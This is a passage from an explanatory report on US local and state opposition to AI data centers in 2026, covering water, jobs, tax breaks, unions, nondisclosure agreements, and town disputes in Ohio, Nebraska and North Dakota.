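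The highest multiplier, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, may need adjusting, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026). The paper points out that the laboratory left out on-site power and the contracts through which technology companies buy electricity directly. Both may include more wind and solar power, which need very little water. Harvard researchers estimated that 472 large US data centers use about 300 billion liters of water a year (roughly 217 million gallons a day), with three-quarters of it tied to electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). That makes indirect use only about three times direct use.

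Estimates of direct water use vary too. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a modeled average of 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing for all US data centers and 1.8 liters for those built for AI. For 100 megawatts of servers, that would mean consuming about 230,000 gallons a day at the overall average and 1.1 million at the AI rate. It is also often unclear whether published figures for "water use" refer to withdrawal or consumption.

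These national totals don't show how much water a particular town will have left. Google's data centers in The Dalles, a small, drought-prone city in Oregon, consumed roughly 550 million gallons in 2025, or about 1.5 million gallons a day. That was nearly 40 percent of the city's total consumption, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data*. The figure shocked residents, who had only recently gained access to reports on the data centers' water use. Although it isn't evidence of a shortage, it shows how much a city's water use can depend on how one company cools its data centers.

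Evidence of actual shortages is weaker. Residents near a $750 million Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated shortly after construction began, Tran notes. The timing makes a connection plausible, but without groundwater measurements from before and after, it can't rule out drought, old wells or other construction.

Peak demand can strain a water system even where water is plentiful. A data center's use on its busiest day can be 3 to 30 times its daily average, while a hospital's is usually less than three times. The typical facility in Cooley and Shimabuku's data withdrew 121,000 gallons on an average day. If its peak were ten times that, the local utility would need pipes, pumps and treatment capacity for 1.2 million gallons, and most of that capacity would sit idle for much of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), by researchers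 at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech, found that some planned facilities may need as much as 8 million gallons on a peak day. It estimates that US data centers could require 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of new peak capacity within four years, around as much as New York City's typical daily supply, according to Danelski.

Ohio is much wetter than eastern Oregon, so an Ohio town is probably more likely to run short of pipes and treatment capacity than of water. As with electricity, the dispute is then over who pays for equipment that only the data center needs. Meta says it pays the full cost of its water and wastewater service in Lebanon and will spend more than $120 million on water systems, roads and utilities there.

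Industry representatives often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study from Virginia. In Cooley and Shimabuku's data on 65 facilities belonging to major technology companies, 91 percent withdrew more than the average large office building, and the median was nearly seven times higher. Both claims could be true, because some of the 65 may be whole campuses, while a state also has many smaller data centers. The 65 facilities are the better comparison for a town considering a hyperscale project.

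ITIF also argues that water is a "convenient hook" for people who object to data centers or AI in general, because it lets them use regulatory procedures that can delay a project. That may explain some lawsuits, but it does not explain the University of Virginia's survey well, since Democrats and Republicans there brought up water in their own words without being asked for a legal argument.

People of different politics describe the problem differently. In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged well permits for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family who was running for county office as a Republican, spoke of farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026).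 Mahoney described water depletion as part of a history of environmental racism, in which some communities get the benefits of industry and others live with the burdens. Both views can lead to the same vote on a ballot measure, but a company that bought water rights at a good price might satisfy a rancher concerned about property and still anger an environmental group concerned about fairness.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

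Trump said in August that if he were a mayor or a governor, he would want a big data center because "the jobs are enormous" (Levy). He was right about construction jobs, but few of those workers stay once the data center opens.

In the table below, the figures for Lebanon and for Richland Parish, Louisiana, are company projections, the second from Meta's *One Year In* (2025). Latitude Media gives industry benchmarks for the most automated campuses, and George Mason University (2026) summarizes a Virginia legislative audit. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright estimated the effect on a typical county. The highest figure is from *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026), by Pitcock, an Oracle executive.

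| Project or estimate | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana, 1,000 megawatts (Meta) | Over 4,000 at peak | About 300 |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | 5,000 at peak | Over 500 |
| Highly automated campus, per 100 megawatts (Latitude Media) | Not given | 25 to 40 |
| Average site in Virginia (George Mason University) | Not given | About 50, half of them contract workers |
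| Typical county with a large data center (Brookings) | Not given | Roughly 100 to 200 |
| Typical Oracle site (Pitcock) | Thousands | Over 1,000 |

Meta's Lebanon projection works out to 0.3 permanent jobs per megawatt, in line with the industry benchmark. Companies have an incentive to make their job numbers sound large, so critics are unlikely to have invented the low ratio. Oracle's figure is the outlier, but it may include workers who are still expanding the sites, since Pitcock describes it as the staffing of sites that "grow, and evolve over time".

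Construction labor is easier to estimate. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* uses a figure of about five person-years of construction work per megawatt. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt campus would need about 5,000 person-years, or 2,500 people working for two years.

Bahar and Wright's estimate is the most useful for a town because they tried to measure the jobs a data center adds. Developers tend to choose counties that are already growing, so a before-and-after comparison would count jobs that would have come anyway. Bahar and Wright instead compared places that got one of about 1,500 facilities with places where a developer had announced a project and then canceled it. Employment in data processing rose 56 percent over the first decade, but wages didn't change, and home prices rose 2 to 5 percent. They had only 52 canceled projects to compare against, so the results are uncertain.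 The data also end in 2024, before most of the largest AI campuses opened.

Georgia's case shows that official job counts can be wrong. In December 2025, state auditors credited the state's data center tax exemption with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. Three weeks later they cut those numbers to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining the error, GPB (2026) reported. Both new figures are 30 percent of the old ones. The study behind the audit had found that only 30 percent of Georgia's data centers existed because of the exemption, so the auditors had apparently first counted the jobs at all of them.

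*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment tied to data centers has grown nationally by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022. The figure is not a count of people on building sites, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. At Lebanon's ratio of construction to permanent jobs, 319,000 construction jobs would leave about 24,000 permanent ones, though this is very rough because it applies one site's peak workforce to projects at every stage of construction.

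An electrician can turn temporary jobs into years of steady work by moving from one data center to the next, but a town's motels and restaurants fill up for two or three years and then empty again. Even so, 300 or 500 permanent jobs are a lot for a poor rural county. The complaint that data centers bring few jobs is strongest where a town has given up a lot of tax revenue or land to get them.

In Texas, critics on the right and left linked jobs to tax breaks. State officials testified in July that they had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers in the state's exemption program. Six of those had broken the program's terms, and at least four of the six hadn't created the required jobs, although the minimum is just 20 for a smaller site and 40 for a larger one (The Texas Tribune (2026)). Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, questioned whether taxpayers had got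 what they were promised and said at that hearing that no exemption "should operate on autopilot". *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers* (2026), from the left-leaning group Every Texan, questioned whether the bargain served the public at all, listing "few permanent jobs" alongside pollution and lost public revenue.

### Did voters connect data centers with AI layoffs?

A person can worry that AI will take office jobs without caring how many people a local data center employs, or vice versa. A local ban on data centers does almost nothing to stop employers from replacing workers with software that runs elsewhere.

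Some national figures did connect the two. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protections and the environment. At Sanders's press conference in April, Jamie Brown of the union National Nurses United said hospitals were using AI to justify unsafe staffing and called the growth of data centers "a workers' rights crisis", according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

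There is little evidence that fear of losing jobs to AI turned many voters against data centers. Survey respondents named bills and water far more often than automation, and opposition to local data centers jumped in the summer while expectations about AI barely changed. Opposition also didn't closely follow layoffs. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October (Lichtenberg), and voters still rejected data centers in November. The layoff figures are weak evidence, because people can fear layoffs that haven't happened yet. Researchers could test the link better by asking the same people about data centers and AI job losses, then checking whether fear for their own jobs predicted how they voted on a local measure.

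Goldman's economists compared the 319,000 construction jobs with their count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The difference between these figures can't show whether AI has created more jobs than it destroyed, because the layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the construction figure is an estimate of jobs above a trend. The two groups of workers also rarely overlap, since a laid-off customer service worker can't easily become an electrician.

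### What the state gives up and what the county collects

States usually subsidize data centers by waiving sales tax. Texas exempts qualifying sites from its 6.25 percent state tax on servers, software, cooling equipment and electricity, so a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $62.5 million. The savings recur because operators replace much of their hardware every five to seven years, and the exemption can last up to 20 years. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* reports that between 38 and 40 states now offer a similar exemption.

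The cost of the Texas exemption has grown much faster than officials expected. It was $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget. In 2023, the state comptroller projected about $180 million for 2027–28, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April. Good Jobs First, a group that opposes public subsidies for private businesses, puts the projected cost at $3.3 billion, as Ruddock reported. That figure covers the two-year budget for 2028 and 2029, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), or about $1.65 billion a year. Officials now say that even their forecast of more than $3 billion is too low, because they expect to approve about ten more data centers a month.

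Texas would not collect the full $3.3 billion by ending its exemption, because some companies would build elsewhere. Georgia's own exemption cost the state $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and state auditors reported that 70 percent of data centers would exist without it (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025)). If those data centers accounted for 70 percent of the exempt purchases, taxing them fully would have raised about $332 million. The extra economic activity that the exemption attracted brought in only $41.5 million in state taxes.

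Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas, likewise told The Texas Tribune that a state comes out ahead even if it loses half the investment, as long as it taxes the rest in full. Bahar and Wright also found that the location of hyperscale sites depends on power, land and fiber-optic connections, and that incentives for these sites equal only about 2 percent of construction spending. For data centers that rent space to other companies, incentives equal 62 percent, so repeal could affect them much more.

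The industry says this leaves out the other taxes it pays. A study commissioned by its trade group, the Data Center Coalition, found that Texas data centers generated $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024, but that figure includes taxes from data centers that would have come to Texas even without the exemption. Another argument for exempting the equipment doesn't depend on whether the exemption attracts data centers. In *Texas' data center tax exemptions are good tax policy*, the libertarian Reason Foundation argues that the policy simply treats data centers like manufacturers.

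Property tax, by contrast, goes mostly to local governments. A county assesses the land, the buildings and often the equipment, then charges a percentage of their value each year. To attract a project, it may offer an abatement, which waives part of the bill for a set period. Auditors in Georgia described a representative three-building complex near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion. Its full property tax bill would be $33.6 million a year, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million, or less than a fifth. But the example is based on a small number of projects, and counties collect what they expect only if they assess the property at its promised value. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that this doesn't always happen.

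Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, shows how much local revenue they can bring in. Data centers provide 45 percent of local taxes in the county's fiscal 2027 budget and 69 percent of the year's increase, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county plans to use some of the money for construction projects it would otherwise have borrowed for. It kept its property tax rate unchanged, but rising home values were still expected to add about $141 to the average homeowner's bill, the Blue Ridge Leader reported. Without data centers, the county would have had to raise that rate, cut spending or borrow more.

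Few towns can expect to collect as much tax from data centers as Loudoun County does. Neighboring Prince William County took in $293.7 million from them in the 2024 tax year, up 77 percent from the year before, but it also has many data centers (Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025)). A town with a single project has one large taxpayer, which can appeal its assessment and whose equipment loses value quickly.

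The same project can therefore look profitable to a county but not to its state. Virginia gave up about $1.6 billion through its sales-tax exemption in fiscal year 2025, while Loudoun County collected the property tax. In July 2026 Virginia began to tax the electricity that data centers use, which should recover as much as $600 million a year, but it kept the exemption.

Conservatives often describe the exemption as unfair to other taxpayers. Texas senator Phil King, a Republican, said it shifts the cost of public services to citizens. Matt Brass, a Republican senator in Georgia, said data centers would still be welcome after repeal: "You're just gonna pay, just like everyone else" (Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*). Progressives are more likely to talk about corporate power and what the money could have bought. The Loudoun County Democratic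 Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* calls the policy "corporate welfare for big tech" and lists education, transportation and social services as better uses for the money. In Texas, the organizer Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural residents saw the same officials closing schools and giving billions to data centers.

Of the three grievances, tax breaks have the clearest shared remedy, which is repeal. A conservative who wants equal treatment and a progressive who wants more school funding can both support it, though they may later disagree about whether the state should spend the revenue or cut other taxes.

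### Construction unions against other Democrats

Building trades unions, which represent electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, are among the data center industry's most effective defenders. National union leaders told Levy that their unions were growing faster than ever. Union members often attend crowded council meetings to answer complaints that technology executives avoid. Rob Bair, head of Pennsylvania's building trades council, said data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs" for people who live in the communities where they work, according to Fortune (2026).

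The unions have also opposed Maine's moratorium, a set of proposed Illinois standards that would have made data centers supply their own energy, and an end to Virginia's tax exemption, Fortune reported. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards (Bloomberg Law). In Colorado, leading unions sided with business groups against a bill to regulate data centers, and a few backed an alternative that included a 20-year sales-tax break, according to The Colorado Sun.

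Data center projects put Democratic politicians in a difficult position because construction unions and environmental groups are both important allies. Some unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects (Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*). Pennsylvania state senator Katie Muth told Fortune that it was hard to win fellow Democrats' support for tougher legislation.

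Maine's unions supported a Democratic bill to study possible data center restrictions and withdrew their support only after lawmakers added a temporary ban. Jason Shedlock, who leads the state's building trades council, said the bill had become a "partisan litmus test" for Democrats (E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). In this case, the unions objected to stopping construction rather than to regulation in general.

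Organized labor is divided, as the nurses' position shows. *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes a split between blue-collar workers who build data centers and white-collar workers who fear what AI will do to their jobs. It argues that construction unions could use public opposition to demand better safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Those demands would appeal to many Democrats, but meeting them wouldn't satisfy neighbors who object to the building itself.

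Union leaders' statements don't show how their members voted. An electrician may want data center work in the next county and still vote against one near home. The November returns don't separate union households from others.

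## Local control: reports from towns that fought data centers

Residents of many towns were angry about how they had learned of a data center project and who had approved it, as well as about bills, water and tax breaks. In TrueDot's survey, more voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote than said that the buildings themselves had.

In Mount Orab, Ohio, and Murdock, Nebraska, that anger united conservatives with people they rarely work with. In Harwood, North Dakota, residents with a similar complaint got a measure on the ballot but lost.

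### Mount Orab, Ohio

Mount Orab is a village of 4,300 people about 40 minutes east of Cincinnati. The local port authority, a public agency that promotes development, sold a site of more than 1,000 acres there to DB STU LLC, according to The Brown County Press' *Residents request transparency, voice concerns at Village of Mt. Orab special meeting*. The site is farmland and trees, and in a few places it extends right up to houses.

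Village officials in Mt. Orab had signed nondisclosure agreements, so they couldn't tell residents what the buyer planned to build. Many residents suspected a data center. *In the Dark* (Pepper, 2026) describes a January 2026 public meeting at the village hall, in a room for 15 to 20 people, with another 40 to 50 in the corridors and 75 to 100 outside or in their cars in 20-degree cold. Pepper, a former chairman of the Ohio Democratic Party, wants a conditional moratorium and isn't a neutral witness. But a Brown County Press article, *Mt. Orab residents seek answers on ‘mega-site’*, also reported that many people couldn't get into the council's January 20 meeting.

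A week later, hundreds of people came to a special meeting at the middle school. WCPO reported that the village's attorneys answered most of the questions and conceded that the process had been "atypical" because the developer had bought the land before applying for permits. The attorneys couldn't say whether the project would take months or years.

Council member Eric Lang signed an NDA after taking office but then rescinded it. In early February he was still the only member to have done so, according to The Brown County Press' *Mt. Orab council member takes steps to stop possible data center construction*. He proposed a 180-day halt on data centers and a permanent ban on commercial nuclear plants. Lang argued that the halt should be "a no-brainer" if the project wasn't a data center. The halt passed the first of three required readings, according to WCPO's *Mt. Orab council introduces data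 center moratorium amid community opposition*.

Local newspapers then obtained the confidential sale contract through a public records request. According to The Brown County Press' *Purchase and sale agreement on Mt. Orab mega site*, the contract described the buyer's intended use as "a data center and related improvements". Residents learned this from reporters more than a year after the sale.

The dispute was still unresolved that fall. *Mt. Orab data center debate reignites as commissioners consider new guidelines* (DeLancey, 2026) reports that the council had scrapped a set of modern zoning rules early in the year, and that in September the planning commission was considering a "High Tech Overlay", an extra layer of rules for projects such as data centers. In late October, attorney Nick Owens was still trying to find out what the developer planned.

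### How Conserve Ohio began

Owens is a lifelong Republican who lives a short drive from the village. While looking into the site, he met another local attorney and a real estate agent who were equally alarmed, according to NPR's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026). They built Conserve Ohio, a volunteer network that covers nearly all of the state's 88 counties and includes Democrats, Republicans and independents.

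They objected to more than the secrecy. Owens told NPR that extra money for schools and local government wasn't worth "a constant hum" and pollution, and that hyperscale data centers would require new power plants. He also wanted to preserve a rural way of life, a conservative reason to oppose a project that many environmentalists oppose because of its emissions.

The group has one demand, so its members don't have to agree on much else. It did not endorse any candidate for statewide office. Linda Moodie, an independent who collects signatures for the group, told NPR she didn't trust any of those candidates to do the right thing. She still planned to vote for Sherrod Brown for the Senate because she thought he had been talking about data centers the longest.

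When NPR pressed him, Owens said he could consider data centers on old industrial sites, away from people. That fits the surveys in which Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept data centers elsewhere. Conserve Ohio's own proposal is stricter because it would ban large data centers statewide.

### Why the statewide ban missed the 2026 ballot

Conserve Ohio submitted its constitutional amendment, the 25-megawatt ban, to the state's attorney general in March 2026. In early April the Ohio Ballot Board, which can split a proposal into several amendments, voted unanimously to keep it as one amendment. Splitting it would have at least doubled the number of signatures the organizers needed, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

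Conserve Ohio still needed more than 413,000 valid signatures. As Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* explains, the total must equal 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The signatures must also come from at least 44 counties and equal at least 5 percent of the vote for governor in each, so the group couldn't rely on support from only a few counties. Signatures are due 125 days before the election, which meant July 1 in 2026.

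That left about 90 days, so the group needed roughly 4,600 valid signatures a day. After six weeks it had about 27,000, or some 640 a day, according to VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026). In June the group's database showed 76,626, less than a fifth of the requirement, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). The pace had risen to at least 1,100 a day by then, about a quarter of what the group needed.

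The petition failed mainly because volunteers started late and needed very many signatures. Statewide campaigns often pay people to collect signatures, but Conserve Ohio relied entirely on volunteers, led by residents of Brown and Adams counties. "We've never done nothing like this before," organizer Nikki Gerber told reporters in April. The group later called the July deadline its "best case scenario". Organizers have an obvious reason to play down a failure, but their account fits the numbers. No court or official stopped the petition, and the amendment never went to a vote.

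Conserve Ohio then backed charter amendments banning large data centers in ten Ohio communities, where organizers needed far fewer signatures. Owens said politicians often claim that communities should have a say, and that the ten votes would show what communities wanted. All ten measures passed, which makes it less likely that the petition was slow because of weak public interest.

Henry reports in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the group is now aiming for the 2027 ballot and promised in June to keep gathering signatures. Ohio sets no limit on how long a petition can circulate, so the earlier signatures should still count. At 1,100 a day, the volunteers could collect the remaining 336,000 or so in about ten months. Kasler points out that November's record turnout has made the task harder. The 2027 requirement rises by 10,000 signatures for every additional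 100,000 votes cast for governor in 2026. The volunteers will also need extra signatures to replace invalid ones.

### Murdock, Nebraska

Murdock is a farming village of about 275 people in eastern Nebraska. *In a divided America, the left and right unite* (Weissert and Bryan, 2026) describes a meeting in the village firehouse where conservative farmers sided with the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, against labor leaders. The farmers and environmentalists thought data center development was moving too fast.

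As in Mount Orab, no company had announced a data center. The energy company Tenaska was considering options to buy more than 1,300 acres along a highway elsewhere in the county, and activists feared that this would lead to a data center with its own natural gas plant. Tenaska said only that it was studying power generation for large customers, "whether that is a data center or other form of economic development". A data center operator, CyrusOne, controlled nearly 400 acres outside another town but had not announced a project there.

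Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer whose son still grows corn and soybeans, told Weissert and Bryan that so much land was disappearing each year that "our food source is in trouble". Ken Winston, the Sierra Club's attorney, accepted that data centers would be built somewhere but said communities should be able to refuse them.

Not all farmers had the same interests. Local land typically sells for about $10,000 an acre, and residents said developers sometimes offered four times that or more, so a family with 400 acres could get $16 million instead of $4 million. Higher diesel prices and a drop in soybean exports during Trump's tariff dispute with China made such offers more tempting. Stroy admitted that $40,000 an acre "would be hard to turn down". A conservative who wants to protect farmland may have to oppose a neighbor's right to sell it.

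Mike Gage, who leads the Nebraska branch of the AFL-CIO union federation, supported data centers for the jobs they would create, though he worried that AI was replacing some workers.

Officials in Cass County, which includes Murdock, approved a 12-month moratorium on data center development that might freeze Tenaska's plans. The alliance may have contributed to the decision, but county officials could also have been responding to wider opposition. A temporary halt is easy for the alliance to support because its members don't have to agree on what should follow. Stroy's concern about farmland suggests keeping data centers off cropland permanently, while Winston's position would let each community decide.

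Reporters look for unlikely alliances because they make good stories. The headlines about Murdock and Owens both present conservative opposition to data centers as surprising. A town where only environmentalists objected, or where farmers and environmentalists disagreed, would be less likely to attract a national news agency. The two cases are good evidence of how people with different politics come to work together, but they can't show how often this happens. The surveys are much better evidence of that.

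### Harwood, North Dakota

The industry's only win on November 3 came in Harwood, a town of about 900 people ten miles north of Fargo. The dispute there began much like the one in Mount Orab. *Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed NDAs in July 2025 with Applied Digital, a Texas company that builds data centers. On August 18, the company announced plans for a $3 billion, 280-megawatt data center on farmland southeast of Harwood.

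About 300 people came to the first public meeting a week later, KFGO reported. Dubensky (2025) reported in *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger* that they asked about noise, water, jobs, utility bills and how the data center would change the town. At a hearing on September 2, Mayor Blake Hankey cut off a resident who wanted to criticize how Applied Digital had approached the city, and later asked to have someone removed. On September 10, the council gave final approval while opponents pressed signs against the windows of City Hall, Beach (2025) reported. The council took no public comments that day.

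Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, helped found Voices of Harwood, a group that wanted to change the city's charter to give residents more say over future industrial projects. Swartz complained that only 21 days passed between learning about a new neighbor and seeing the first bulldozers. He also said the group was open to growth, according to KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026).

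Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would have required an independent review of technical information, at least one public hearing, more public disclosure, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence for larger projects. It wouldn't have banned anything or affected the data center already under construction.

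**What Harwood stood to gain.** Applied Digital promised at least 200 full-time jobs with an average salary of $64,000, or almost $13 million a year in total. Some of that would go to people living in Fargo or other towns. Harwood also expected new tax revenue. Dura (2026), in *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers*, reports that officials elsewhere in North Dakota were making a similar case two months before the vote. They included the mayor of Ellendale, where Applied Digital has a larger site.

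In Harwood, local control was also an argument for building the data center, because Fargo, a city of 136,000, was trying to annex about 800 acres that included the site. Hankey said Fargo wanted to "steal this project" for its tax revenue, according to ENR's *Construction of $3B Data Center in North Dakota Spurs Annexation Battle*. He argued that if Fargo succeeded, Harwood would get the noise and traffic without the taxes. Darlene Meyer, a resident, said she had come around to the data center partly because of Fargo's plans, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025).

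The amendment lost by about three to one, with 105 votes for it and 325 against. Nobody polled Harwood's voters about their reasons, but several explanations are plausible. Hankey said the new reviews would be a financial burden for such a small city and could affect other kinds of businesses too. The amendment would also have given residents more say only over future projects, so it offered no relief from the existing project's noise or traffic.

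Swartz blamed the amendment's defeat on the campaign against it and the ballot's wording. The area's chamber of commerce and a coalition of Harwood residents had paid for mailers opposing the amendment. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), Swartz said someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more burdensome, and that he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary. The mailers and the summary may have lost the amendment some votes, but to explain the whole result they would have had to sway 111 of the 325 people who voted no, about a third.

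The result also suggests that crowded meetings can misrepresent local opinion. Hankey had told ENR that most of the opposition came from people in Fargo or elsewhere outside Harwood. Only Harwood residents could vote on the amendment, and most of those who voted sided with the mayor. Hankey had an interest in dismissing his critics, and some residents may have accepted the data center only once it was under construction. But 300 people at a meeting, some of them from other towns, are weak evidence of what most local voters want. The crowds in Mount Orab may not represent local voters either, and there has been no vote on the site to check.

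### Why officials sign nondisclosure agreements

The Village of Mount Orab (2026) defended its nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in a public statement that February. It called NDAs standard practice and said they let a company and a community evaluate each other in private before either makes a final decision. WYSU (2025) reported that the port authority in Wilmington, Ohio, said those involved had to be under NDAs until the parties reached a commitment, to keep valuable information from competitors.

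Developers have reasonable commercial reasons for keeping their plans confidential. A developer that reveals its plans early may alert a rival to a good site with available power, or have to pay more for the land it still needs. A town that insists on full disclosure could lose the project to one that requires less.

Mount Orab also said that signing an NDA does not approve a data center, and that the village would still have to consider any zoning changes, infrastructure connections or tax incentives at a public meeting. Applied Digital made a similar argument about Harwood. Its executive vice president, Nick Phillips, told Rogelberg that the company holds town halls, public forums and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

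Residents often get their say after the important decisions have been made. In Mount Orab, DB STU already owned the land, which was zoned for industry, so the project might not need a rezoning vote. Five of the council members were new, and the village admitted that most of the council had only recently learned the project's details. In Harwood, all of Applied Digital's public meetings before the approval took place within about three weeks. In Wilmington, many residents said nobody had discussed the project publicly until a school board approved the terms of payments that would replace normal property taxes.

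Residents of Trenton, Ohio, where construction was under way on 140 acres, raised similar concerns about transparency, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026). Uncertainty about the companies' plans also worried people in Murdock, but county officials there paused development, so residents had less reason to feel bypassed.

NDAs can also be narrower than the ones residents objected to. Fargo's agreement with Applied Digital included clauses to ensure the city could comply with open records laws, while Harwood's did not, according to MinotVoice's *Harwood, Fargo mayors signed confidentiality agreements*. The company accepted both versions, so it evidently didn't need the stricter secrecy to negotiate.

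Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* reports that the agreement in Mount Orab was almost identical to one that another company allegedly had an official sign in Piqua. The resemblance suggests that the village signed a standard document instead of negotiating its own terms. It doesn't prove that the same company was behind both projects, because developers may use the same template. After the Mount Orab agreements became public, Adam Bird, a Republican state representative with constituents in the village, introduced a bill to ban elected leaders of Ohio villages, townships and county boards from signing such agreements.

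### Who should have the final say

Some opponents of data centers also fear preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one's decisions. Residents of Mount Orab and Harwood were angry mainly with their own local officials, but Winston's concern in Nebraska that communities must be able to say no is closer to the fear of preemption. Matt Gardner of the North Dakota League of Cities, which is generally neutral on data centers, also told the Minot Daily News that decisions should stay local. He saw Harwood's vote as an example of local government working properly.

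Ohio's constitution lets cities and villages govern themselves, but their local regulations can't conflict with general state laws. The legislature could therefore try to override the ten local charter amendments that ban data centers by passing a law on where data centers may be built. The statewide petition would give opponents stronger protection by putting a ban in the state constitution. The legislature couldn't override that ban with an ordinary law, though federal law still could.

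There are also serious arguments for having a higher level of government decide where data centers go. Supporters, including Trump, say data centers help the United States compete with China. A town has little reason to weigh that benefit when it has to live with the noise. If every town refuses, the country gets no new data centers, even if most people would accept some. Data centers' demand for power also affects electricity prices and shortages far beyond the host town. Fargo made a smaller version of this argument when it claimed to be better able than Harwood to handle the project's infrastructure (Gall, 2025, *Harwood Approves $3B Data Center Despite Resident Opposition, Fargo Annexation Threat*).

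But none of these arguments requires secrecy. A state could choose sites through public hearings, starting with the old industrial land that Owens said he would consider.

Conserve Ohio's amendment would also limit local control, because its statewide ban would prevent a town from choosing a large data center even if nearly everyone there wanted one. An Ohio town in Harwood's position would lose the option its voters and council had preferred. Opponents of data centers can defend the ban on other grounds, such as farmland or electricity prices, but not by saying that each community should decide.

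Many opponents wanted residents to have more power over local officials, and they were willing to use state government to get it. Bird's bill would take away a power that village and county leaders now have. People who wrote to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council asked whether the state could require public hearings before officials finalize a deal and ban NDAs that hide its terms. In Ashville, the state's Supreme Court overruled a fiscal officer who had refused to certify the residents' petition (Vugrincic, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court sides with Ashville residents*).

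## How outlets and campaign groups of left and right told the result

In the days after the vote, outlets on the left and right published similar accounts of who had lost. They agreed much less about why voters had turned against data centers, who was to blame and what should happen next.

On the right, Fox Business ran Betz's article as news, not opinion. The New American, a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, published Kyrylenko's *Voters Revolt Against AI Data Centers, Rebuking Trump's Technocratic Agenda* (2026). The conservative blog Legal Insurrection published Eastman's *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech's AI Data Center Boom* (2026).

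On the left, Capital B published Mahoney's article the day after the election, and Common Dreams published *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (2026) the same day. The Intercept followed with Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (2026), and Truthout with Arria's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

The table compares their headlines, summaries and opening lines, which are all that many people see of an article online.

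| Article | Fact put first | Grievance put first | Who lost or was to blame | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betz, Fox Business | Voters in 10 states backed restrictions | Electricity costs | Nobody named | Nothing proposed |
| Kyrylenko, The New American | A voter revolt | Washington ignoring ordinary people | Trump | Nothing proposed |
| Eastman, Legal Insurrection | Every measure but one went against data centers | None | Big Tech lost, and China may have won | Nothing proposed |
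| Mahoney, Capital B | Nearly 40 towns rejected projects | Utility costs | Silicon Valley | A say for residents over what gets built |
| Common Dreams | 43 of 44 measures passed | Energy use | Big Tech | Lawmakers should rein in the AI boom |
| Mansoor, The Intercept | The Democratic landslide | Water use | "Tech oligarchs" | Nothing proposed |
| Arria, Truthout | 40 of 41 measures passed | Environmental impact | Republicans and data centers both lost | Nothing proposed |

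### Shared facts and shared mistakes

The outlets agreed on the result partly because they used the same sources. Truthout, on the left, and Legal Insurrection, on the right, both linked to one CNBC article, which Political Wire also quoted. CNBC had relied on Ballotpedia's count, so the outlets' agreement doesn't independently confirm that count.

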